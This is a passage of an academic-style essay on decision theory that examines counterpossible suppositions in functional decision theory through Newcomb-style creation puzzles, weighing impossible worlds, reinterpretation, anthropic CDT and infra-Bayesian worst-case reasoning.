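Critics have looked for cases where the rule gives the wrong prediction. *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, which Francesco Berto and three colleagues published in 2018, gives the pair "if it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". These should sound incompatible under the rule, but both sound true. Williamson answers that people can override a rule of thumb when they think carefully. Kocurek observes that this makes it hard to say what could count against Williamson's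 explanation.

Williamson also argues that our intuitions about counterpossibles prove unreliable when we think them through. Suppose someone answers "11" when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that he would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps, 0 would be 1. He gave 0 right answers, so he would have given 1. Williamson's opponents reply that if 5 + 7 were 13, the laws of arithmetic would be different, so we can't assume that each of these steps would still be valid.

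This reply is awkward for FDT. Its defenders need some mathematical steps to work under the supposition, because Prometheus has to get "both" when he works through a function that returns "both". But they also have to stop him from inferring from "it returns both" and "it returns one" that the two acts are the same. So they can neither reject ordinary mathematics altogether nor accept all of it under the supposition.

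If Williamson is right, the fact that "box B would be empty" seems a better answer than "box B would contain a million" does not support it. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) explains that a rule of thumb's false results feel just as intuitive as its true ones, so a philosopher who relies on intuition may be relying on faulty data. This warning applies to the kind of evidence that encouraged FDT's inventors, which was how easily people reason about impossibilities.

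The best evidence against Williamson comes from technical work rather than from how sentences sound. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no algorithm can tell which formulas of standard logic are valid. But computer scientists have proved that anyone who had the answers to the first problem could solve the second. Matthias Jenny, whose argument Kocurek's survey reports, takes this to mean that if the first problem were solvable, the second would be too. Algorithms are abstract objects and exist necessarily or not at all, so this is a counterpossible. If it were trivially true, it would also be trivially true that if the first problem were solvable, every other problem would be too, and computer scientists know that claim is false. A follower of Williamson can reply that computability theory needs only the proof, and that the conditional is just a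 convenient way of teaching it.

### Worlds where mathematics is different

The simplest alternative to the standard account keeps its definition and adds impossible worlds, which are descriptions of how things couldn't have been. This makes "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" true and "if water were hydrogen peroxide, life would go on as usual" false, because life dies out in the closest impossible worlds where the seas are full of hydrogen peroxide. Most metaphysicians regard worlds as something like sets of sentences, so they don't object to a set that includes a contradiction.

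It is hard to say which impossible worlds are closest. The agent's function actually returns "one", but we can describe two worlds in which it returns "both". In the uniform world, it returns "both" whoever computes it, so Prometheus makes nobody and the payoff is 0. In the split world, it returns "both" when the agent computes it and "one" when Prometheus does, so he makes her and she gets 1,200. The split world is contradictory, but we have already allowed contradictory worlds. FDT gives its usual verdict only if the uniform world is closer.

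Lewis's recipe for similarity supports the opposite conclusion. As Kment describes it, we keep history the same until just before the supposed event, allow a small break in the laws of nature, and let events unfold from there. If the event is the agent's choice, her birth is unaffected, so the split world is closer and she takes both boxes, like a CDT agent. If we suppose instead that her function has a different output, the recipe gives no answer, because a function's output has no date. Schwarz complains that we have no good account of how to suppose a claim that isn't limited to a time and place, even when the claim is possible.

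The philosopher Daniel Nolan discusses a principle called the Strangeness of Impossibility, according to which every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. Kocurek's survey gives a counterexample. A student writes a program that looks for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim "If the program printed 'Contradiction!', Peano arithmetic would be consistent" seems false. But under the principle, we should imagine that the program printed the word because of a computer fault, since that is possible. Arithmetic would then still be consistent, and the claim would be true. In fact, we assume that the computer works properly and imagine that arithmetic is inconsistent.

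This example gives FDT some support, since people seem willing to suppose that a calculation comes out differently even when they could instead suppose that the machine breaks down. An agent who supposes only that she takes both boxes can likewise make the supposition possible by imagining that a cosmic ray strikes her brain. Prometheus would then have correctly predicted "one" from her function, and she would still exist. An FDT agent who accepts Nolan's principle must therefore suppose a different output, not just a different act.

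Adding impossible worlds also weakens the logic of conditionals. Normally, if two people would both be sad, it follows that one of them would be. But if we suppose that inferring "P" from "P and Q" is never valid, we can't use that inference within the supposition. Nolan accepts that almost any rule can fail in some impossible world, while Berto and colleagues limit these failures by restricting which worlds count as close. FDT's supposition is only about one function's output, so its defenders can reasonably keep the laws of logic. They still need a rule that extends the change in output to Prometheus but no further.

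### Graphs with necessary truths

Other philosophers use graphs instead of closeness. A graph can include a node for a necessary truth, and we can set that node to a value it couldn't have, just as we set a node for an ordinary event. The usual example is the set whose only member is Socrates. The set exists because he does, so the graph has an arrow from Socrates to the set. Removing Socrates therefore removes the set, but making 2 + 2 something other than 4 doesn't, because no arrow runs from that sum to the set.

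The graph for Prometheus works the same way, with the output of the agent's function as the necessary truth. Philosophers such as Jonathan Schaffer and Alastair Wilson developed these models to explain how one fact can hold because of another, so FDT's graphs are less peculiar than they may look. But the arrows are assumptions of the models. In the example, we know which way the arrow points because we already believe that sets depend on their members. A critic who doesn't believe that Prometheus's prediction depends on the agent's function will leave that arrow out.

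People don't always follow the arrows either. The arrow runs from Socrates to the set, so removing the set should not remove Socrates. Yet Kocurek says that "if the set had not existed, Socrates would not have existed" just seems true. We appear to reason backwards from the missing set to its member, much as an EDT agent reasons backwards from her act to the lesion.

### Changing what the words mean

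Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, try to do without impossible worlds. They use the example of Pluto, which astronomers stopped calling a planet in 2006 when they changed the definition. An astronomer might have said, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres, Eris and many other objects would be planets too." The astronomer means that if we used "planet" in a way that included Pluto, we would have to include the others, which is true. The sentence would be false if it meant that a change in Pluto's orbit would change the orbits of the others.

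On their view, such a conditional keeps the facts more or less as they are and changes how we describe them. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020), in *Against Conventional Wisdom*, had already argued that conditionals can do this, against the usual assumption that we always describe an imagined situation in our actual language. Kocurek and Jerzak extend the idea to "not", "and" and "or". To evaluate a conditional, we look at pairs of a possible world and a way of interpreting the words. An impossible world is then a possible world under a different description. They prove that, for a simple language, their theory makes exactly the same inferences valid as a theory with impossible worlds.

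They don't mean that these conditionals are about language. "If Pluto were a planet" doesn't mean "if people called Pluto a planet". The person making the supposition changes the interpretation, so the imagined situation needn't have any speakers in it. We can say that even if there were no people, Ceres would be a planet if Pluto were one.

This matters for the uncreated branch, where there is no agent to use the words "my function". The living agent can supply the interpretation herself. For example, she can imagine that Prometheus reads a blueprint for a two-boxer and creates nobody, and she can use the name of her own function for the one in that blueprint. Everything in this situation is possible, although her use of the name is unusual.

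Kocurek and Jerzak are confident of their view only for logical words and are more cautious about mathematics. Someone who says "if Fermat's last theorem were false" may be changing the meaning of a word, but it is less obvious which word. FDT's suppositions about a function returning a different output are mathematical, so FDT would need the more speculative part of their theory.

### This function, or whichever function she uses

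In his paper on FDT, Kocurek avoids most counterpossibles by distinguishing two readings of "my function". On the fixed reading, the phrase always names the function the agent actually uses, so a different output is impossible. On the flexible reading, it names whichever function the agent uses in the world being considered, so the output can differ.

We can compare this with "the number of planets is even". There are eight planets, and 8 couldn't have been odd, but there could have been nine planets. So "the number of planets could have been odd" is false if we are talking about the number 8, and true if we are talking about however many planets there might have been.

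The two readings give the same results for some agents. Write *f̂* for "whichever function she uses", and a double bar for "on the supposition that". Kocurek's condition, which he calls Counterfactual Robustness, is

$$P(\hat f=f\ \|\ \hat f\text{ returns }a)=P(\hat f=f\ \|\ f\text{ returns }a)=1$$

According to the first part, if the agent supposes that whichever function she uses returns *a*, she is certain that she would still be using *f*, and so that *f* returns *a*. According to the second, if she supposes that *f* returns *a*, she is certain that she would still be using *f*, and so that whichever function she uses returns *a*. Under each supposition, the other also holds, and Kocurek shows that, with a few modest assumptions, the two then have the same consequences.

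Few people meet this condition. When someone who normally takes one box imagines taking both, she will probably imagine thinking differently. Kocurek allows for exceptions, such as artificial agents that know their source code, a person who has learned her function from years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or a decision theorist so devoted to one theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended.

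Knowing the code isn't quite enough, though. A program that has read its code knows that it uses *f*, but it can still suppose that its programmers had written something else, just as someone who knows she lives in Paris can suppose that she had moved to Tokyo. The condition requires the agent to keep *f* even while she supposes that it gives an output it can't give. Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares hold the agent's knowledge of her own theory fixed. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses *a* in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility and close to Kocurek's flexible reading.

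### Where the flexible reading stops

Kocurek doesn't apply the flexible reading to creation, so what follows is an inference from his definitions and not a claim of his.

He defines "my function", on the flexible reading, as the function the agent uses at each world *where she exists*. In Newcomb's problem this makes no difference, because she exists whatever she chooses. In Prometheus's problem, the definition excludes the branch where Prometheus never creates her, because she uses no function there. So "whichever function I use returns 'both'" is true only in worlds where she exists.

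Suppose Prometheus is right 90% of the time. When the agent supposes that whichever function she uses returns "both", she supposes that she exists and takes both boxes because he misjudged her, which is worth 1,200. When she supposes that it returns "one", she also exists, and gets 1,100. So she takes both boxes. She has not deliberately updated on her existence, but by supposing something about the function "I use", she excludes the case in which she doesn't exist, just as updating would.

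If Prometheus is infallible, the supposition may be impossible even on the flexible reading. If his infallibility is just a fact about the story, the agent can still imagine a world where he makes a mistake, and she again compares 1,200 with 1,100. But if a mistake is strictly impossible, no possible world contains her with a function that returns "both", and on the standard account everything follows from an impossible supposition.

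The fixed reading does cover the branch where the agent is never created, because the name she uses for *f* now still refers to *f* in worlds where she was never born. If *f* returned "both", Prometheus would probably have found this out and left her blueprint in the file. But it is impossible for *f* to return "both", so this conditional is a counterpossible. The other reading starts from a possible supposition, but it doesn't cover the branch she is asking about.

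Counterfactual Robustness fails in creation cases even for an artificial agent with perfect knowledge of its source code, so the two readings still give different verdicts. The second part of the condition requires that, if *f* returned "both", the agent would certainly still be using *f*. In Prometheus's problem, the agent would probably not exist in that case. The probability that it would still be using *f* is 0.1 if Prometheus is right 90% of the time, and 0 if he is infallible.

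Whether this is a defect depends on which verdict one wants. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a daughter who uses the flexible reading considers only worlds where her father had her. With our earlier figures, refraining is worth 100 and having a child 60, so she refrains and avoids the misery that Schwarz held against FDT. Someone who takes one box from Prometheus will see the same restriction as a fault. Schwarz's own suggestion also has this restriction, because "I am the kind of agent who takes both" can be true only in a world where the speaker exists.

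### Naming the function by its blueprint

A defender of one-boxing could describe the function without mentioning the agent. Prometheus has her blueprint whether or not he creates her, so "the function" could mean whichever function an agent built from that blueprint would use. The blueprint could have contained different instructions, so a different output is possible. If it had described a two-boxer, Prometheus would probably not have used it.

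| What the agent supposes | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| This very function returns the act | 990 | 120 |
| Whichever function she uses returns it | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Whichever function the blueprint describes returns it | 990 | 120 |

The repair restores FDT's figures without a counterpossible, as long as "this blueprint" means a particular sheet. If it means the design itself, the supposition is impossible again, because that design couldn't have described a different function. An infallible Prometheus never builds a two-boxer, so "would" in the description has to refer to what the described function returns when given Omega's speech as input, as in Leong's treatment of Parfit's Hitchhiker.

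The version in which Prometheus checks for a gene and does no reasoning is a harder test. Suppose the gene is part of what makes people take one box. On the fixed reading, an FDT agent still takes both boxes. If she instead supposes that the blueprint described a two-boxer, the smallest change to the blueprint may be to remove the gene. In that case Prometheus wouldn't have made her, so she takes one box, just as an EDT agent gives up smoking because of the lesion.

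She could add that the gene must stay as it is while the rest of the sheet changes. That gives the right answer, but only because she already knows that the gene merely correlates with her decision. She still has to decide what depends on her function, which the blueprint was supposed to make unnecessary.

The description would have to be different for other creators. The father in Procreation, for example, had no blueprint of his daughter. She could speak of "whichever function my father used", but he may not have used her function, in which case she would be supposing something about his decision rather than her own.

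### Do the probabilities still add up?

If the agent keeps the fixed reading and accepts that her supposition is impossible, she still has to assign probabilities to what would follow from it. Schwarz doubts that these assignments would obey the laws of probability. For example, *f* might in fact return "one" while she supposes that it returns "both". She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because otherwise she couldn't rely on 0 and 1 being different. Those axioms entail that *f* returns "one", and whatever follows from certain premises should itself be certain, so "*f* returns one" should have probability 1. But "*f* returns both" also has probability 1, because she has supposed it, and two claims that exclude each other can't both have probability 1.

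This matters for FDT's foundations. Decision theorists justify maximising expected utility with representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if she were maximising it. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can adapt the philosopher James Joyce's theorem for CDT to FDT, but Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

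He adds that the theorem also requires an act to be certain to take place when we suppose that it does. FDT breaks this rule in blackmail cases and in the uncreated branch.

Kocurek answers the worry about coherence by distinguishing the language a theorist uses to describe an agent's beliefs from the language the agent thinks in. Words such as "not" may work differently in the two. For example, a logician may not accept that every claim is either true or not true, so in her own terms "P or not P" needn't be certain. The theorist can still say that each world either makes her sentence "P" true or doesn't, and that the probabilities of these two groups of worlds add up to 1.

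The same applies to someone who supposes a contradiction, such as "P and not P". Her sentence is true in all the worlds she is considering, because her word "not" has an unusual meaning there. The theorist gives probability 1 to the worlds where her sentence is true and probability 0 to a contradiction in the theorist's own terms. The laws of probability hold in the theorist's language even if they fail in hers. Kocurek's *Hyperlogic* develops a formal system for talking about different logics, which he says can combine both kinds of "not" without contradiction.

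For Prometheus's agent, this means we can attach payoffs to worlds rather than to her sentences. In the worlds she supposes, her sentence "*f* returns both" is true. If each of these worlds has exactly one payoff in our terms, and their probabilities add up to 1, the expected value is a proper average, even if her arithmetic, as she would state it, is no longer consistent.

Kocurek's reply shows that such probabilities can be coherent, but it doesn't extend Joyce's theorem to FDT. It also doesn't answer Schwarz's other complaint, since nobody takes both boxes in the uncreated branch, whatever "not" means there. A defender of FDT could say that the rule should apply to outputs rather than acts, because supposing that the function returns "both" does make it certain that it returns "both". But someone would then have to prove a version of the theorem for preferences between outputs.

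### Which reinterpretations are reasonable?

Coherent probabilities still don't tell the agent which worlds to consider. On Kocurek's view, she looks for a possible world and a reinterpretation of her words that together make "*f* returns both" true, and there are many. Suppose Prometheus is infallible. Three of the candidates give three different payoffs:

| Reinterpretation | What happens | Payoff |
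|---|---|---|
| "*f*" stands for a two-boxing function, both in her and in the blueprint | Prometheus makes nobody | 0 |
| "*f*" stands for a two-boxing function in her, but for the old one in the blueprint | He makes her and she takes both | 1,200 |
| "Both" means what we mean by "one" | He makes her and she takes one box | 1,100 |

The last of these is easy to reject. Kocurek and Jerzak describe an imaginary town, borrowed from the philosopher W. V. Quine, where people say "and" when they mean "or", and vice versa. Nobody would call that a new logic. Similarly, an agent who swaps the names of two acts hasn't supposed that she does anything different.

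The other two are harder to choose between, because they correspond to the FDT and CDT verdicts. Someone who thinks Prometheus's prediction depends on the agent's function will naturally change the word for both of them, while someone who thinks his prediction was finished before her birth will change it only for her. Kocurek says that the reasonable choice depends on context and that "not anything goes", but he admits that the problem of counterpossibles remains here. In his survey, he also leaves open whether it makes sense to have degrees of belief in counterpossibles, and when they would be rational.

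He doubts that one ordering of worlds, or one graph, will work for every problem, and suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which orderings or graphs bring them the most utility in typical situations. This could work for Newcomb's problem, where an agent who uses the wrong ordering finds an empty box and can try another ordering. It would mislead an agent in Prometheus's problem, because only agents Prometheus has made can learn, and among them those who take both boxes always get $100 more. A designer could correct for this by training on the whole file of blueprints and scoring each unused one as 0, but she would then be deciding how much the branch where the agent is never created should count.

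## Two methods that avoid impossible suppositions

FDT requires an agent to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't return, and there is no settled account of what would follow. Two other methods reach similar verdicts without that supposition. The first keeps CDT's way of evaluating acts but changes what the agent believes about where she is. In the second, she tests whole policies against a list of ordinary environments and uses an imaginary reward to remove those where the predictions about her are wrong. Both methods work in Newcomb's problem, but the Prometheus case is harder because when Prometheus predicts "both", there may be no agent to apply them to.

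### An agent who may be the prediction

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the agent in such detail that she can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. As with Parfit's driver, this gives a CDT agent a reason to do what the predictor rewards. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate how strong the reason is. If she thinks the two equally likely, taking one box has an even chance of causing the predictor to put $1,000,000 in B and an even chance of just costing her $1,000. Her expected gain from taking one box instead of both is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

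The same reasoning applies to an infallible Prometheus who simulates the adult that each blueprint would produce. As before, existing is worth 1,000 and not being created counts as 0. If the agent is the simulation, taking one box causes Prometheus to make a real agent, who also takes one box and has 1,100, while taking both leads to 0. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her 100. With a probability of one half for each, the expected value of one-boxing is higher by 0.5 × 1,100 − 0.5 × 100 = 500. A CDT agent with these beliefs takes one box whenever the creation of the real agent is worth more to her than $100.

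This is CDT's usual supposition, in which the agent imagines one act turning out differently and leaves every other run of her reasoning unchanged. As Cooper and colleagues point out, she can influence either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which agent she is, whereas in FDT a single decision influences both.

She also doesn't have to ignore the fact that she exists. A CDT agent normally takes both boxes because her existence rules out the uncreated branch. But if Prometheus uses simulations, a simulated agent hears Omega's speech in that branch too, just before Prometheus files away her blueprint. The agent therefore can't tell from hearing the speech which branch she is in.

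### Counting the copies

The probability of one half comes from a rule called Generalised Thirding, which the game theorists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proposed in 1997. Under this rule, an agent's credence in each position she might be in is proportional to the expected number of copies of her in that position.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and on heads decides at random whether to fill box B. The real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation each have an expected number of copies of one half, so the agent has a one in three chance of being the simulation. Under a rival rule, Halfing, the agent learns nothing about the coin from facing the boxes, since she would face them either way, and her chance of being the simulation is one in four. One-boxing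 is ahead by about $332,667 under the first rule and $249,250 under the second, so the dispute doesn't affect the choice here.

In Prometheus's problem, the number of copies depends on the agent's own policy. A one-boxer has one simulated copy and one real one, so she gives a credence of one half to being each. A two-boxer has only a simulated copy, so an agent who expects to take both boxes must be certain that she is the simulation. If she took one box on this occasion, however, Prometheus would make a real agent, who would take both and have 1,200. That is better than 0, so she has a reason to abandon her policy. A policy is "ratifiable" if an agent who expects to follow it has no such reason to abandon it. With this Prometheus, only one-boxing is ratifiable.

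The result still holds if he makes mistakes. Suppose he simulates 80% of blueprints and tosses a coin for the rest, so that he creates 90% of one-boxers and 10% of two-boxers. A one-boxer then has 0.8 simulated copies and 0.9 real ones on average, so her credence that she is simulated is 0.8 / 1.7, or about 0.47. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff, by (0.8 × 1,100 − 0.9 × 100) / 1.7, or about 465.

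Suppose a more cautious Prometheus runs two simulations and makes the agent only if both take one box. An agent who expects to take both boxes thinks the other simulation will take both whatever she does, so her own act makes no difference to whether Prometheus makes the agent. Two-boxing is then ratifiable, and Prometheus never makes her. One-boxing is also ratifiable, and is worth 1,100. So CDT with these beliefs permits the better policy, but it doesn't require an agent who has settled on the worse one to change.

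### From simulations to other kinds of dependence

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this approach works whenever something depends on the agent's policy. They call such things "dependants" and describe each by a function from the agent's probabilities of choosing her acts to the dependant's probabilities of choosing its own. They want to know when CDT, given suitable beliefs about where the agent is, permits the policy that was best beforehand.

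Their main example is about twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and makes her choice on two separate awakenings, and she counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, she thinks that Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

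$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

Dorothea can reproduce this formula exactly by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each awakening, follows the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so her credence in being simulated is 6/7. Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating (worth about 2.08 when judged beforehand), cooperating with probability 0.36 (about 1.68) and cooperating with probability 0.88 (about 2.19). The third is the best policy available to her, and the second is the worst.

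Exact models of this kind exist only for certain formulas. A formula with a square root, for instance, has none. Cooper and colleagues therefore offer two approximations. The first can get as close as we like to any continuous function (one without jumps) by using more simulations. The second matches only the effect of small changes to the policy the agent expects to follow, which is possible if the function has a well-defined slope at that policy. They also propose a rule that uses no simulations, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", under which the agent's credence in being a dependant also reflects how strongly the dependant responds to small changes in her policy.

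For the exact models, the local ones and the general rule, they prove that a policy is ratifiable exactly when its value, judged beforehand, does not slope upward toward any act. The best policy always passes this test, because an upward slope would lead to a better one. Dorothea's worst policy also passes, because the slope there is zero, even though a move in either direction would improve it.

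These results require each dependant to randomise independently on each occasion. A simulated agent who decides by tossing a coin may take one box when her real copy, tossing a different coin, takes both. The simulation model would not describe Prometheus if he could foresee how the real coin would land.

The results also require continuity. A Prometheus who creates only agents certain to take one box violates this, since he rejects an agent who does so with probability 0.999 and accepts one who does so with probability 1. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of where the agent is can handle every problem with such jumps while meeting two modest requirements. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. The second requirement made a two-boxer certain she was Prometheus's simulation.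 The theorem doesn't rule out suitable beliefs for this Prometheus, but the paper's constructions don't provide them.

### Proofs, coloured shoes and selfish simulations

Prometheus may judge a blueprint without simulating anyone, perhaps by proving on paper what the adult would choose. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with the prediction, on the grounds that only a thing's behaviour should determine whether she could be that thing. This is much harder to believe when the prediction is a line of algebra than when it is a simulated person. A proof contains nobody who hears Omega's speech, so an agent who hears it has excellent evidence that she isn't a proof.

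Cooper and colleagues accept that such beliefs may conflict with what the agent sees. Suppose that twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours. If each twin considers only the positions in which she would see her own shoe colour, CDT may no longer permit the best policy. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to positions with different observations from her own. This makes "I may be the prediction" look more like a way of weighting the sum so that CDT gives the desired result than a belief about where she is.

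The method also differs from FDT when Prometheus checks for a gene. Cooper and colleagues judge policies beforehand as EDT does, by asking how well things would probably go given that the agent has a certain policy. They note that if a predictor uses the agent's DNA, a CDT agent has no reason at any time after her birth to commit herself to one-boxing. But if one-boxers tend to carry the gene, an agent who follows their rule takes one box, whereas an FDT agent takes both. The rule would even seem to imply that the smoker in the lesion problem has some credence that she is her own lesion.

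Even in a perfect simulation, the agent's choice depends on what she cares about. The paper gives every copy the same utility function, which depends on how the whole story ends. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated agent may think of the real one as herself, with the same past and the same plans for the money. In Prometheus's simulation, she would be acting for someone Prometheus hasn't made. If she cares only about how things go for her, her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, and taking both boxes gives her another $100 if she is real, so she takes both. She takes one box only if she wants the real agent to exist, which is the preference HonoreDB relied on.

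A simulation good enough to make the agent doubt whether it is simulated also changes the problem. The simulation must remember a childhood and understand Omega's speech, and then Prometheus switches it off. If such a simulation is a person, the branch where the agent is never created still contains a short life and somebody who can choose. The method doesn't help with a branch that contains nobody.

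### Planning for the worst

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed the second method, infra-Bayesianism, for a different purpose. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to a problem with Bayesian reasoning, in which an agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and revises them as she learns. The usual guarantees that this works assume that one of her descriptions is true. But the world contains the agent herself and other things at least as complicated as she is, so she can't expect her descriptions to include the true one.

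An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses hypotheses that only partly describe the world. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments, and the agent need not assign probabilities to them. She chooses the policy whose worst case across those environments is best. Kosoy and Appel imagine an opponent called Murphy who picks the environment. Their introduction now refers beginners to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which explains the same rule as minimising the greatest expected loss.

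*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the original sequence, shows how to represent a predictor. For each policy the agent might have, we define an environment in which the predictor has predicted that policy, whatever the agent does. If she acts against the prediction, she receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana, and the interaction ends. Murphy wants her to do badly, so he never picks an environment in which she has any chance of Nirvana.

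In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, this gives:

| Agent's policy | Environment predicts "one" | Environment predicts "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She takes one box. Nirvana is a fiction, but the table never requires a function to return an output it can't. Each environment contains a definite prediction, and the agent could follow either policy in it.

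Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the first working implementation of an agent of this kind. It handles only simple problems with finitely many outcomes, but they report that it finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem, where standard learning agents can fail. This result is encouraging for the general approach, but it doesn't cover agents whose existence depends on their policy, because the agent in Newcomb's problem always exists and can therefore prove the predictor wrong.

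### Nobody there to contradict him

With an infallible Prometheus, the table changes:

| Agent's policy | Environment predicts "one" | Environment predicts "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Take both | Nirvana | 0 | 0 |

If Murphy picks the environment that predicts "both", Prometheus does not create the agent. A one-boxer would reach Nirvana by contradicting this prediction, but she is never created, so she never chooses. Each policy therefore has a worst case of 0, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

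*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* finds the same failure in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In its example, box B holds either $100 or nothing, and the other box holds $1. Suppose the agent would take only B if she saw it full and both boxes if she saw it empty. Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor predicts that she would take both either way. B is then empty, so she takes both and gets $1. Her policy's worst case is therefore $1, the same as for an agent who always takes both. The post describes her as "locked out" of showing the predictor's mistake, because she never sees the full box. If Prometheus doesn't create her, she can't act at all.

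The post gives a condition, pseudocausality, that separates problems like these from the ones the device can handle. Pseudocausality requires that if a course of events can happen under one policy, it can also happen under any other policy that would act the same way throughout it, even if the two policies differ in situations that don't arise.

The infallible Prometheus fails this test. Under the policy of taking both boxes, he files the blueprint away, so nobody faces the boxes. The policy of taking one box is also consistent with this outcome, because the two policies differ only when someone faces the boxes. Pseudocausality therefore requires some chance that he files away a one-boxer's blueprint too, but under his creation rule he never does.

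According to the post, perfect predictors are a problem only when the agent has to make a good situation worse in order to make it possible, not when she makes a bad situation worse in order to prevent it. Prometheus's agent faces this problem because she gives up $100 to make her life possible, as does Parfit's hitchhiker, who gives up $1,000 to make it possible to be in town.

A crueller creator puts the agent in the second position. Suppose he makes an agent, whose life will be worth −1,000, only if he predicts that she will work for him. If she refuses, he punishes her, which lowers her payoff by another 100. If her policy is to work, her worst case is −1,000. If her policy is to refuse, Murphy can't pick the environment in which the creator predicts she will work, because she would exist there and contradict the prediction. That leaves the environment in which she is never made, so her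 worst case is 0. She therefore refuses, even though the creator is infallible. The Nirvana device can keep an agent from being created when her life would be bad, but it can't ensure that she is created when her life would be good.

### A small chance of being made anyway

The tie disappears if Prometheus sometimes makes agents he should reject. Suppose that in the environment where the prediction is "both", he still makes the agent one time in a hundred. A one-boxer there has a 1% chance of contradicting the prediction and reaching Nirvana. A 1% chance of an infinite reward still has infinite expected value, so Murphy has to choose the environment where the prediction is "one", and she gets 1,100. A two-boxer's worst case is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12. If Prometheus is right 90% of the time about both kinds of agent, the worst cases are 990 for the one-boxer and 120 for the two-boxer, the same as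 for a UDT agent who counts the uncreated branch as 0.

The reward in Nirvana has to be infinite. If it were only 100,000 and the chance of being made by mistake were one in a thousand, Murphy would pick the wrong prediction for the one-boxer, because that prediction would be worth only 100 to the one-boxer. She would still do better than the two-boxer, who would get 1.20, but that 100 has nothing to do with what one-boxers receive from Prometheus.

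One-boxing has a worst case of 1,100 if there is any chance of a mistake, and 0 if there is none. Leong worried about treating an infallible predictor differently from a very slightly fallible one, and here the difference is as large as it could be. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also treats the transparent boxes with and without a small error as separate problems, and gives a condition under which an infra-Bayesian agent can come close to the best decision.

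*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* gives three remedies for the infallible case. In the first, the agent forms an intention, but one time in a hundred, say, a coin makes her do the opposite, and the predictor foresees the coin as well. Suppose an environment wrongly predicts that she intends to take both boxes. When the coin is going to reverse her intention, Prometheus expects her to take one box, so he makes her. She then notices that she intended to take one box, which contradicts the prediction, and reaches Nirvana, so Murphy has to avoid this environment. The worst-case values are 0.99 × 1,100 = 1,089 for intending to take one box and 0.01 × 1,100 = 11 for intending to take both. This remedy works only if the agent sometimes acts against her intention and the creator sometimes makes her because the coin will reverse it.

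Under the second remedy, a wrongly predicted agent has an infinitely small chance of contradicting the prediction, and Murphy must avoid even that chance. One-boxing is then worth 1,100 against an infallible Prometheus, and two-boxing is worth 0. Nothing in the story supports this chance, since Prometheus never makes anyone he expects to take both boxes. We add it because we already think the theory should ignore his mistaken predictions.

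The third remedy drops Nirvana and lists, for each policy, the courses of events that the predictor allows. The post proves that an agent who does this chooses the same policy as UDT when the list comes from a single environment that depends on her policy. In Prometheus's case, a one-boxer has 1,100 and nobody makes a two-boxer, so the list restates his creation rule. The mathematics is consistent, but the agent has to assume the link between her policy and her creation from the start, and the method does not help her decide whether that link exists.

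The post calls its survey of decision problems "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent begins with the right description of each problem. It considers it more interesting to ask whether she could learn that description by facing the problem repeatedly. An agent whom Prometheus wrongly rejects learns nothing from the mistake. A defender of infra-Bayesianism could therefore accept the tie and argue that no theory should guarantee success where no one can ever observe a mistake about the agent. But this would also mean giving up on the transparent boxes problem with an infallible predictor, where FDT and UDT agents do well.

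### Keeping a branch that the evidence rules out

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, Nirvana gives the same answer as an EDT agent who is certain that the prediction is correct. The theories differ once the agent has observed something, because an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't discard the branches that her observation excludes.

Aryal and colleagues explain how this works. The agent represents a possible environment by a probability distribution *μ* over courses of events, a weight *λ* and a fixed sum *b*. The value of a policy there is *λ* times its expected payoff, plus *b*. When she observes that the world is in some set *L* of possibilities, she makes the change

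$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mu((1-L)\,g)\big)$$

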